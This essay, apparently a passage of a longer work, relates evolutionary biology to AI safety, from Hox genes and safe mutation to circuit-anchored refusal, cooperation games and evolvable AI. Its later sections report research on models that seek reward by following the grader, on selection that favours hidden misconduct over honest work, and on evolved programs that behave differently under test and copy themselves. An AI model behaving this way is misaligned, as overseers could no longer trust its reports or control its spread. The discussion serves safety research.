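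Natural selection can only act on variants that exist, and the way an embryo grows makes some variants much more likely than others. Biologists call this developmental constraint or developmental bias. Uller, in *Developmental bias and evolution*, reports that David Houle's team measured more than 50,000 fly wings and found that mutations produced some shapes often and others rarely. Studies of butterfly eyespots and mammal teeth found a similar pattern, and some forms that seem plausible never appeared. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* objects that both terms misrepresent the role of development in evolution, but the dispute does not affect the practical point that mutations produce some bodies much more easily than others.

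Some genes also hardly change over very long periods. The best-known examples are the Hox genes, which control what each region of the body, from head to tail, becomes. *HOX gene complement and expression in the planarian Schmidtea mediterranea* notes that a mutation in one of them can give a fly legs in place of antennae. Hrycaj and Wellik (2016), in *Hox genes and evolution*, report that these genes do the same basic job in flies and vertebrates. According to *Patterns of Conservation and Loss of Hox Genes in Xenacoelomorph Lineage*, the part of the Hox protein that binds to DNA has changed very little since the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago.

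*The Theory of Facilitated Variation* (Gerhart and Kirschner, 2007) explains why such genes stay the same. A working protein has sites on its surface that must fit other molecules precisely. Most changes to those sites damage the protein, and purifying selection removes the animals that carry them. Mutations do arise in Hox genes, so this is like rejecting bad candidates after they appear. A variation operator that never changes the stopping weights would be stricter than anything known in Hox genes.

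### How conserved parts can help variation

About 79 per cent of mouse genes have sequences that date from before the Cambrian. Gerhart and Kirschner argue that this conservation helps evolution rather than hindering it. In their theory of facilitated variation, animals build new traits mostly by using old components at new times, in new places or in new amounts. *Facilitated Variation*, which builds on the theory, adds that small random mutations therefore have a good chance of producing a large, useful change.

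Many body processes adjust to one another. When a forelimb evolved into a bat's wing, the bones changed length and thickness. The muscles did not need separate mutations to match, because muscle cells position themselves relative to the bones. More nerves grow out than are needed, and those that meet a muscle survive. Blood vessels grow towards cells that are short of oxygen.

Embryos are also divided into small regions, about 100 in an insect and perhaps 200 in a vertebrate, each with its own combination of active control genes. One region can change without disturbing the others. A fruit fly uses the same process to grow a leg on its thorax and mouthparts on its head.

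A third reason is what Gerhart and Kirschner call weak linkage, in which a simple signal triggers a complex, built-in response. In some fish and reptiles, temperature or crowding determines sex, while in other vertebrates a chromosome does. The underlying machinery is similar, so evolution could replace the trigger without redesigning the response.

The company could build its robot in this way, with a fixed routine that brakes both wheels and backs away. Mutations could change which sensor readings trigger the routine, so a later model could start using a heat sensor without evolving braking again. But weak linkage makes a trigger as easy to remove as to add, and one mutation might leave the braking routine intact with nothing to trigger it. The company would have to protect the existing triggers as well as the routine.

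### Robustness and evolvability

A trait is robust if most mutations leave it unchanged. The company wants stopping for people to be robust, but robustness seems to conflict with evolvability, since mutations that don't change a trait give selection no new variants to act on. Wagner (2007), in *Robustness and evolvability*, examined this conflict using RNA, a chain molecule that folds into a shape. Many sequences fold into the same shape. He studied sequences of 30 units, and each unit can change into any of three others, so every sequence has 90 neighbours one mutation away.

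For a single sequence, robustness does conflict with access to new shapes, because the more of its 90 neighbours keep its shape, the fewer new shapes there are among them. But when Wagner considered all the sequences that fold into a given shape, he found that the more robust shapes had more new shapes within one mutation. Robust shapes tend to have far more sequences, and different sequences mostly have different new shapes next to them. A population can therefore spread across many sequences without losing its shape, and reach different new shapes from each.

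Wagner checked this by simulating populations that each began as 500 identical sequences. Each sequence mutated once per generation, and the simulation replaced any mutant that lost the original shape with a copy of one that had kept it. After ten generations, populations with a very robust shape were one mutation away from an average of 2,118 new shapes, compared with 874 for those with a fragile shape. The robust populations had built up more variety because fewer of their mutants had been eliminated.

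The original shape in this simulation is like an ethical boundary, and the search rejects any sequence that lacks it. This strict rule still left plenty of room for variety because a great many sequences had the shape and mutations connected them. If the company can make its robot stop for people in two ways, it should prefer the one that keeps working under many settings of the other weights.

However, a new shape is not necessarily useful. Wagner also counted how many mutations a blind search needed to reach a particular target shape, and the robustness of the starting point made almost no difference. *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability* reproduced both of his main relations in RNA, but *Evolvability and robustness: A paradox restored* (2017) questions how far they extend beyond it. The weights of a robot controller may not behave like RNA sequences.

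### Conserved genes protect their owner

The comparison with ethics fails in one important way. Selection preserves Hox genes because animals with damaged ones tend to die or leave fewer offspring, not because the genes prevent harm to other creatures. A cat's Hox genes, for example, help build a body that is very good at killing birds.

Purifying selection protects a gene that an organism needs, but selection often works against ethical boundaries because breaching them can raise fitness. The company therefore has to protect the force limit from selection.

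Conserving a gene does not always conserve its effect. In mice, the Hox10 genes prevent ribs from growing on the lower back. Snakes grow ribs even in regions where their own Hox10 genes are active. Hrycaj and Wellik describe an experiment in which researchers put a snake's Hoxa10 gene into mice and it blocked rib growth, so the gene had not lost this ability. The relevant change was in another stretch of the snake's DNA, which had stopped responding to Hox10 proteins.

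The same thing could happen to the robot if the company froze its stopping weights. Mutations elsewhere might make the robot approach people from the side, where it has no sensor, or weaken the stopping signal's effect on the wheels. The robot would still hit people, even though the frozen weights hadn't changed.

### Safe mutation for neural networks

One approach limits how much a mutation changes the network's behaviour instead of which weights it changes. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea when most evolved networks had only tens or hundreds of weights. A network with a million weights evolves very slowly if mutations change only a few at a time, but changing many at random usually ruins the network. Some weights also matter far more than others, since a change near the input affects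 every later layer.

Their method records the parent's sensor readings and outputs during its normal evaluation. It then gives the same readings to a mutated copy and calculates the divergence, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two networks' outputs, averaged over the recorded moments. This requires some computation but no further trials in the world.

The simpler version, safe mutation through rescaling, changes the weights in a random direction and adjusts the size of the change until the divergence reaches a chosen target. One very sensitive weight can then make the whole mutation tiny. Safe mutation through gradients avoids this by calculating how strongly the outputs respond to each weight and dividing that weight's random change by its sensitivity. Suppose the search draws a change of 0.2 for each of two weights, with sensitivities of 10 and 0.1. It changes the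 first by 0.02 and the second by 2, and each change shifts the output by about 0.2.

On a small memory task, ordinary mutation succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, while the gradient versions succeeded in all 20 and were faster. When the team mutated the finished networks again, those produced by the gradient versions also kept more of their performance. Results on a maze task were mixed. With a network of 16 hidden layers, rescaling did poorly, and the gradient version that needs the least computation did no better than ordinary mutation, possibly because it lets a weight's positive and negative effects cancel out. But that same version did best on networks with up to 101 layers or about a million weights. It was unclear which features of a task favour which version.

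"Safe" here means only that the child behaves much like its parent, so a dangerous parent will have dangerous children. Lehman later suggested that operators that limit change in this way might help with safe exploration, assuming that larger changes in behaviour are more likely to be harmful, but he did not test this.

Averaging can hide a rare, large change, as it can in a test of average force. A change of 0.01 in one output at every moment gives a divergence of 0.0001. So does a change of 1 at a single moment out of 10,000, and that might be the moment when a child reaches for the robot. If the parent never met a child during its evaluation, the divergence would not cover that case. The company could record a separate set of encounters with people, allow almost no change in those, and allow large changes elsewhere.

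### Anchoring the features behind refusal

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) applies a similar idea inside language models. Its method, Circuit-Anchored Evolution, is designed to find the internal activity that makes a model refuse harmful requests and hold it steady while the model improves at other things.

"Evolution" has a looser meaning here than in the rest of this subject, because there is no population of models, only one model that repeatedly trains on material it generates. In one training method, EVOL-RL, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. In the other, Abs-ZERO, the same model sets the tasks and solves them. Neither method rewards refusal, so training can weaken the model's tendency to refuse without lowering its score, and this weakening is a form of misevolution.

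To find the activity behind refusal, the team used transcoders, which are additional networks that translate the activity in each layer of a model into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, which makes them easier to interpret than the raw numbers. The search for the relevant features has three steps:

1. Give the original, well-behaved model 1,429 harmful prompts from three collections.
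2. Score each feature by multiplying its activity by the rate at which the log-probability of refusal changes with that activity. A feature with an activity of 3 and a rate of 0.2 scores 0.6.
3. Keep the features whose average score reaches a threshold, and of those, only the ones that qualify in all three collections.

The team calls the result the safety circuit, and it contained 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of the features. They compare it to Hox genes, in which they say mutations are almost always lethal. That claim is too strong, since *A heterozygous duplication variant of the HOXD13 gene caused synpolydactyly type 1* traces a Hox mutation through a five-generation family, where it caused malformed hands and feet.

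Training then maximises

L_evol − λ·L_anchor.

L_evol is the ordinary training objective. L_anchor measures how far the circuit's activity has moved from its original values on a sample of reference prompts, and λ sets how much that movement counts. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Liu, Fu and Ho also give a simplified form, which is the squared change in a feature's activity divided by twice its variance. With a variance of 1, a feature that falls from 3 to 2 adds 0.5 to L_anchor, and one that falls from 3 to 1 adds 2. The other features can change freely.

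They say this keeps the circuit's displacement within a small bound, but the formula sets no bound. It applies a weighted penalty of the kind that Ramirez and colleagues criticise, so a large enough gain in the training objective can outweigh the penalty for any given movement of the circuit.

### Results with and without the anchor

The team trained three small models for 500 steps and tested them on 520 harmful requests that had played no part in finding the circuit. Without the anchor, all three models lost about a quarter of their refusals, mostly in the first 200 steps. These are the figures for EVOL-RL:

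| Model | Refusal before training | Refusal after unanchored training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.04% | 69.85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.65% | 75.38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.22% | 72.13% |

With the anchor, all three models kept refusing more than 95 per cent of harmful requests under both training methods, and they improved about as much on the reasoning benchmarks as the unanchored models. After 5,000 steps, Gemma-2-2B still refused 95.81 per cent of harmful requests with the anchor, compared with 61.24 per cent without it. Its capability score was 45.37 with the anchor and 45.82 without.

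The refusal rate of a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, stayed at 98.47 per cent with the anchor and fell to 69.85 per cent without it. The second figure is the same as Qwen3-4B's, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Liu, Fu and Ho also tried the more usual approach of adding a reward model, a separate network that scores the safety of each answer. Their reward model, Beaver-Cost, slowed the loss of refusals but did not stop it, and the models improved less at reasoning. Beaver-Cost also has to process every answer the model generates, whereas the anchor only requires measuring the circuit's activity on the reference prompts.

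This is good evidence that the anchor beat that particular reward model, but weaker evidence that anchors are better in general, because another reward model, or a different weight on the same one, might have done better. A reward model also scores what the system writes, whereas the anchor measures internal activity through transcoders. These stay fixed while the model changes, so their readings could become less accurate as training goes on.

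### What the proof assumes

The team also guarantees that if L_anchor is at most ε at the end of training, the average probability of refusing a harmful request has changed by at most C√ε, where C is a constant. Dividing ε by four halves the bound.

The proof first uses Pinsker's inequality to show that when L_anchor is at most ε, the distribution of the circuit's activity shifts by at most √(ε/2). It then assumes that the probability of refusal changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the circuit's activity. Together these give the bound, in which C grows with the number of features in the circuit, their maximum possible activity and the sensitivity of refusal to them. Liu, Fu and Ho do not calculate C for any of their models, so the theorem doesn't give a minimum refusal rate.

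The second step is the weak one because it treats refusal as approximately a function of the circuit's activity alone, and uses the same function before and after training. Liu, Fu and Ho say that the theorem does not assume the circuit controls refusal, which they regard as a question for experiment. But the proof depends on that assumption, and on the rest of the model continuing to respond to the circuit in the same way.

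For example, suppose the probability of refusal is *s* × *w*, where *s* is the circuit's activity and *w* is the strength with which later layers respond to it. At first *s* is 1 and *w* is 0.99, so the model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests. Training leaves *s* at 1 but lowers *w* to 0.5. Because L_anchor is zero, the theorem implies that refusal cannot have changed, but it has fallen to 50 per cent. The same thing happened with the snake's ribs, where the DNA that responded to the gene changed while the gene stayed the same.

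The team's own experiment also casts doubt on the idea that refusal depends on the circuit alone. When the team set the circuit's activity to zero in Llama, the model still refused 48.7 per cent of harmful requests, down from 96.2 per cent. The circuit clearly matters, because changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no consistent effect.

That result does not strictly disprove the assumption, because a function of the circuit alone could equal 0.487 when the circuit is off. But the model would then be equally likely to refuse every request, including one for a cake recipe. More likely, other features also contribute to refusal, and the anchor does not protect them. Testing the model on harmless requests with the circuit off would help settle the question.

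Liu, Fu and Ho offer a second theorem for circuits that miss some of the relevant features, but its proof wrongly assumes that the missed features score below the threshold. By definition, every feature of the true circuit scores at or above it. The case for the method therefore rests on its strong measured refusal rates, not on the proofs.

### The strength of the anchor and its cost

Liu, Fu and Ho give λ as 0.1 for the main comparison, but where they report a separate test of different strengths on Llama, they say they use 0.8. Refusal in that test reached only about 90 per cent at 0.5, so it is hard to see how 0.1 could have kept refusal above 95 per cent for the same model under the same training method. Anyone repeating the work would have to find the right setting again.

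The value of λ matters because a strong anchor also makes the model refuse harmless requests. The team tested this on 1,000 ordinary requests and reports that a value of 0.8 keeps such refusals below 18 per cent, which could still mean nearly 180 refusals. Reasoning scores also began to fall slightly at very high values of λ. Those scores measure only improvement, not whether the anchored models found fewer new kinds of solution or would adapt less well to new conditions.

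The method also needs a model that already behaves well, transcoders for that model, and gradient-based training. A search that randomly mutates programs or lists of weights has no gradient to add the anchor to. It could reject children whose circuit activity had moved too far, but only after making them.

### Refusal as a small part of ethics

Even a perfect anchor would protect only what the circuit controls. A model could refuse all 520 harmful requests and still flatter its users, invent test results, or rank job applicants unfairly. In such cases the request is acceptable and the harm lies in how the model carries it out, so there may be nothing to refuse. Similarly, the cleaning robot runs over a child's hand while carrying out a reasonable request to clean the floor.

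Liu, Fu and Ho could find features for refusal partly because refusal is easy to recognise and researchers have large collections of requests that models should refuse. Anchoring honesty or consideration for bystanders would first require a similar collection of cases and a model that already handled them well. The anchor also does not change the original training objective, so EVOL-RL still rewards only performance on its tasks.

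## Making selection favour good conduct

Circuit anchoring holds a good tendency in place while training rewards something else. The bottom-up proposal instead changes what selection rewards, so that candidates that behave acceptably also leave the most copies. The company could fill its simulated building with neighbours who complain, refuse the robot entry or switch it off. A robot that blocks doorways would then lose cleaning time, collect less dirt and leave fewer copies, even though the fitness function has no term for blocking doorways.

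The bottom-up approach that Allen, Smit and Wallach described is appealing because the designer does not need a complete theory of right and wrong. It might also reduce adaptiveness only slightly, because a clumsy ancestor of a careful robot would do somewhat worse instead of being eliminated at its first mistake.

Wallach reports that some game theorists and evolutionary psychologists think evolution produced part of human morality, and he suggests that engineers may be able to evolve it again in artificial life forms. He also warns that, although a computer has no greed unless someone programs it in, evolved agents might acquire it because greed may be essential to evolution.

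### Danielson's moral robots

In *Artificial Morality: Virtuous Robots for Virtual Games* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson has small programs, which he calls robots, compete in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The moral robots do better than the amoral ones.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Suppose two cleaning robots share a corridor, and each can either collect the dirt in its half (cooperate) or sweep it into the other's half (defect). If both cooperate, each scores 3. If both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each robot scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

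Danielson let his robots communicate and test one another's principles before they played. A conditional cooperator cooperates only with players that would cooperate in return. Two conditional cooperators score 3 each when they meet, while a defector that meets one scores only 1, so moral restraint is advantageous even in a single round.

But another of Danielson's robots, the reciprocal cooperator, also defects against players that cooperate unconditionally. It scores 5 against them, while the conditional cooperator scores 3, and the two robots do equally well against everyone else. Selection therefore favours the reciprocal cooperator as long as the population contains unconditional cooperators.

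The result also depends on the robots' ability to check each other's principles. Game theorists consider cooperation in a single round impossible without it. According to Encyclopedia.com's article on artificial morality, later researchers expected less of ethics than Danielson had. Most of them relied on repeated meetings between agents.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that after each round the two robots meet again with probability *w*. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat robots score 3 in every round, so each can expect a total of

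3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

A constant defector that meets tit-for-tat scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). In a population of tit-for-tat robots, a rare defector therefore gains no advantage as long as

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The table adds a third robot, which alternates between defecting and cooperating.

| Chance of another round | Tit-for-tat against itself | Constant defector against tit-for-tat | Alternator against tit-for-tat |
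|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.2 |

If the building's manager starts moving the robots to a different corridor every day, *w* might fall from 0.9 to 0.2. Defectors then leave more copies, even though nobody has changed the controllers or the scoring, and cooperation disappears over the following generations. The threshold of 0.5 also applies only to constant defection. The alternator beats tit-for-tat whenever *w* is below two thirds, so a designer who has tested against one kind of cheat may have set *w* too low for another.

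A high *w* also doesn't guarantee that cooperation will evolve in the first place. A single tit-for-tat robot among constant defectors loses the first round, then defects like the others, and ends one point behind them. At *w* = 0.9, tit-for-tat robots can spread among defectors if more than about 5 per cent of their games are with each other, so the designer could start them off in a cluster.

Tit-for-tat became famous after doing well in a tournament of this game, for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs. The encyclopedia article points out that this success shows only that tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, meaning that it is in a player's interest to use it if enough others do. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, each of which is a feasible moral norm. Somebody still has to decide which are acceptable and steer the population to one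 of them.

### Reputation and punishment

Repeated meetings work as an incentive because the injured party can retaliate, a mechanism biologists call direct reciprocity. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes it with a simpler game, in which a cooperator gives up *c* so that its partner gains *b*. Here the threshold for *w* becomes *c*/*b*, so if the cooperator gives up 1 and its partner gains 4, a 25 per cent chance of meeting again is enough.

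Reputation extends the incentive to strangers. If a robot dumps dirt on one neighbour, others that hear about it may refuse to cooperate. In a well-known model by the biologist Martin Nowak, the threshold is again *c*/*b*, but it applies to the chance that a player knows its partner's record. Both mechanisms need information about particular partners, as *Evolution of Cooperation with Heterogeneous Conditional Cooperators* notes, so neither works on a robot that can change its name or wipe its record.

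Bystanders can also punish. *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators* (Battu, 2021) starts from the established finding that people who punish free riders at a loss to themselves can sustain contributions to a common pool. Its simulated agents, like many real people, give more readily when others have given. But this loss tempts people to leave punishing to someone else. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson also showed in 1992 that punishing nonconformists severely enough can stabilise almost any behaviour, good or bad.

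These mechanisms don't protect everyone, which is a problem for an ethical boundary. According to the encyclopedia article, work on artificial morality commonly gives reciprocity and fairness a larger role at the expense of altruism. A toddler or a cat can't retaliate against a cleaning robot or damage its reputation. The company could have parents and pet owners complain on their behalf, but the robot's fitness would then depend on what those people notice.

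### Breeding tame foxes

Domestication, which some writers propose as a model for governing the evolution of AI, gives much more direct evidence that selection can shape conduct. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for a single trait, their reaction to people. His team scored how each young fox responded when an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it, but did not train the foxes.

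Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, reported in 1999 that the team usually let no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed. The friendliest class of foxes, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do, made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by the time she wrote. The team also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became more hostile, so life on the farm does not explain the friendliness.

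In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the founding foxes of Belyaev's experiment to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. They mainly disputed the popular claim that selection for tameness also brought spotted coats and floppy ears, since some of these traits existed before the experiment began. They did not overturn the finding that tameness responds to selection. But because the founders' ancestors had lived with people for decades, the experiment doesn't show how quickly selection could tame a wild fox. Suitable variants were present from the start, which may not be the case in a search for a considerate robot.

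The breeders also scored foxes only on their behaviour towards people, so a tame fox may be as dangerous to hens as any other.

### Learning agents with moral rewards

A designer can also put the moral incentive in the agent's own reward, as Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi did in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). People write the moral reward for these hybrid agents, and each agent learns how to earn it. The agents played three repeated games in pairs: the prisoner's dilemma, the volunteer's dilemma (in which someone has to make a sacrifice for everyone's benefit) and the stag hunt (in which both players do best if they cooperate, but each risks being the only one who does).

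The rewards stand for different ethical traditions. A utilitarian agent receives the sum of both players' payoffs. One virtue agent receives a reward for equal payoffs, and another for the kind act of cooperating. An agent that follows a norm loses points if it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. With the payoffs from the corridor, and with the virtue rewards scaled from 0 to 1, four of the reward functions look like this:

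| Reward function | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Equality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kindness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of ethics matters a great deal. The utilitarian and the kind agent do best by cooperating whatever their partner does, so a selfish partner can take 5 points from them in every round. The equality agent does best by matching its partner, and two such agents can settle into permanent defection because they are rewarded as much for equally low scores as for equally high ones. The norm follower loses nothing by defecting against a defector, which protects it, but it also gains nothing by trying to restore cooperation.

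The same team later applied the idea to a language model in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). They trained a version of Google's small Gemma 2 model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with either a utilitarian reward or one based on the norm against betraying a cooperator. A model that had first learned to play selfishly could unlearn this when they switched it to moral rewards. Some of the moral strategies carried over to two-player games that the model had not trained on.

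That is encouraging, since a boundary that applied only to the training game would be little use. But all the games offered two options and a known table of payoffs, so the right conduct was easy to score. The moral reward is also part of the agent's training, not its environment. If a population of such agents competed for customers or computing time under the ordinary payoffs, the utilitarian would lose to the selfish agent every time they met.

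### Conduct that lasts while it pays

The main objection to the proposal is that selection rewards what the selector can observe, so good conduct lasts only while someone observes and rewards it. The falling *w* in the corridor was one example. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out in *Alignment by Socialization* what happens when the environment rewards good conduct only some of the time.

In their model, all the copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80 per cent of generations the environment rewards completing the task, and in the other 20 per cent it rewards following the rule. Only the copies that took the rewarded action reproduce, so a line of agents that always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. If every successful copy leaves two offspring, a line in which 95 per cent of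 copies choose the task grows by about 5 per cent a generation in the long run. A line grows fastest, by about 21 per cent a generation, when 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent follow the rule.

Selection in this model therefore favours lines that show each behaviour as often as the surroundings reward it, even when the behaviour is bad. If customers prefer a robot that shoves the cat aside in 5 per cent of generations, the most successful line will shove the cat 5 per cent of the time. Violations disappear only where the surroundings never reward them. This exact match depends on all copies facing the same conditions at once and on all-or-nothing reproduction. Brennan and colleagues note that the best mix of behaviours can change without these assumptions.

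Brennan and colleagues use "socialization" for an agent's learning of such trade-offs from human rewards, and they show that later training can undo it. Suppose an agent chooses between following a rule and doing its task in proportion to a count for each. Both counts start at 1, and each reward adds 1 to the count for the rewarded action. After 98 rewards for following the rule, the agent chooses the task 1 per cent of the time. If it then trains where only the task is rewarded, ten rewards raise that to 10 per cent and 98 raise it to 50 per cent. Ten times as much socialization would take about ten times as many task rewards to reverse. But violations begin long before the agent's usual behaviour changes, and an agent that forgets old experience loses its good habits sooner. Brennan and colleagues therefore see a place for prohibitions where a single violation could end a deployment, though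 a mistaken prohibition can also do harm.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a model of selection to show that penalising the misconduct a monitor detects can favour hidden misconduct over honest work. The monitor then reports fewer problems, and the developers may believe they have solved them. Developers may avoid this effect by ensuring that cheating brings no advantage even when nobody detects it, or by rewarding an agent for honestly reporting that it cannot do a task. For example, the company could reward a robot that returns to its dock and signals that it can't clean around a sleeping child. It would have to check some of these signals, because otherwise selection would favour robots that always gave up.

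### Models that follow the grader

An agent that can work out what its selector rewards might pursue the reward directly, and behave well only because good behaviour happens to earn it. This reward-seeking is a motive and can produce good behaviour, whereas reward hacking is a way of getting a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to give a random odd number. A stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

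To measure the tendency, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented articles and textbooks. The first set implied that graders reward a certain style of code while the developer, OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The second set reversed the two preferences. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy uses the style minus how often the second does. If the first uses it 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points. A model that followed the developer's preference instead would have a negative gap. Both sets of documents discuss both styles, so familiarity with a style should not by itself produce a gap. Other versions of the test replaced the developer with users or with an invented European law.

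They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether the documents had implied that graders reward honesty or task completion. This made little difference to the early version.

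The measure also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. In a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points, although it changed far less in a second, weaker reward hacker. The main finding still comes from one training run at one company. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, and further work is needed to establish when it does.

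Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework, called trait selection decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model has 10,000 practice runs. If they all involve one task, a habit suited to that task can gain from every run. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, a habit suited to one task can gain from only 100 runs, but the habit of finding out what the grader rewards can still gain from all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at first.

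This creates a conflict for the company, because varied tests are also the standard defence against controllers that exploit the quirks of one simulator. The company should still vary its tests, since a controller with 200 weights is too simple to represent a grader. But varied tests could lead a capable language model to learn one general way of cheating instead of many narrow ones.

How common a behaviour is at the start also matters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training reinforces a behaviour in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its average advantage in reward. A good habit that appears in 10 per cent of answers with an advantage of 0.5 gets a push proportional to 0.05. A cheat that appears in 0.1 per cent with an advantage of 2 gets a push proportional to 0.002, which is 25 times weaker. The cheat may catch up later, but a developer who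 measures both quantities beforehand has some warning. The report found that the two together predicted the spread of behaviours more accurately than frequency alone.

### Whether motives must match the pressure

Selection for reward does not have to produce a desire for reward. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains how evolution gives animals inner stand-ins for natural selection, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. An animal spits out a bitter berry because it tastes bad, without knowing anything about poison or fitness, and would do the same if the berry were harmless. Such a motive can also persist when acting on it no longer leads to reproduction, as Ecoffet and colleagues observe of sexual desire and birth control.

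A robot bred to be gentle might likewise acquire an inner response to anything shaped like a person, and stay gentle in homes where nobody scores its behaviour. This possibility is a serious reply to the claim that selected conduct must always be a pretence, but it doesn't tell the company which motive it will get. During training, a model that cares about honesty and a model that cares about its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty, so the company cannot tell them apart by their scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several things a misaligned AI might pursue to do well under selection, and that each carries different risks.

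The company can improve its chances by starting with candidates that already behave well for reasons unconnected with the score, and by never letting the score reward bad behaviour. The foxes are still a less reassuring precedent than they seem, because a fox could not work out that its friendliness decided whether it would breed, and so had no reason to fake it. A language model trained on text about how developers train and grade such models may be able to infer that its behaviour decides whether it is selected.

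## Controlling which systems are copied

Belyaev's team decided which foxes bred, so a fox that snapped at people left no cubs in the tame line, however healthy it was. The company has the same power over its robot controllers, because they are lists of numbers in a database and only its own server copies them. It can require that no other machine copy a controller, and that the server copy only controllers that have passed the written test. This rule applies to the whole search, works whatever a candidate's goals are, and limits how far a mistake can spread.

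Letting a company choose which controllers are copied protects people only while the company controls the copying. If customers could download a controller, alter it and pass it on, they would also be choosing which versions are copied. An AI agent that could rent a server and install itself there could spread without anyone choosing to copy it.

### Evolvable AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, he relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. AI development meets all three, since there are many systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in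 special circumstances, such as between relatives or where others return favours, and Hendrycks thought very advanced AIs were unlikely to be in those circumstances.

In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, systems spread through an open environment, and traits that help them spread become more common.

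Their evidence about ecosystems comes partly from Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and nobody scored them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and relied on their neighbours for them. Hosts then evolved resistance, and after that other programs evolved that exploited the parasites.

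Self-copying can emerge without anyone writing code for it, as it did in Richards's (2026) *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, which started with random 32-byte programs that mutated and interacted in pairs. Programs that solved a mathematical task got more chances to interact. Under limits that Richards compares to a metabolism, programs more often evolved to stop early when the system tested them, but to run past that point and copy themselves during interactions. Like Ofria's organisms, they behaved differently outside the test. A rule against self-copying should therefore restrict what a program can write to, because a ban on recognisable copying routines would miss the ones that nobody designed.

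### How much screening is enough

Suppose a harmful variant of an AI agent leaves 1.1 copies for every copy that a harmless one leaves, perhaps because it finishes jobs faster by skipping a safety check. Screening removes a share *d* of the harmful copies before they can reproduce, and never removes a harmless one. The ratio of harmful to harmless copies is then multiplied each generation by

1.1 × (1 − *d*).

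The harmful variant keeps spreading if this number is greater than 1, and it declines only if *d* is greater than 1 − 1/1.1, or 9.1 per cent. The table shows what happens to a variant that starts as one agent in a thousand.

| Harmful copies removed | Change in the ratio per generation | Generations until half the agents are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | +10% | 72 |
| 5% | +4.5% | 157 |
| 8% | +1.2% | 579 |
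| 10% | −1% | Never |
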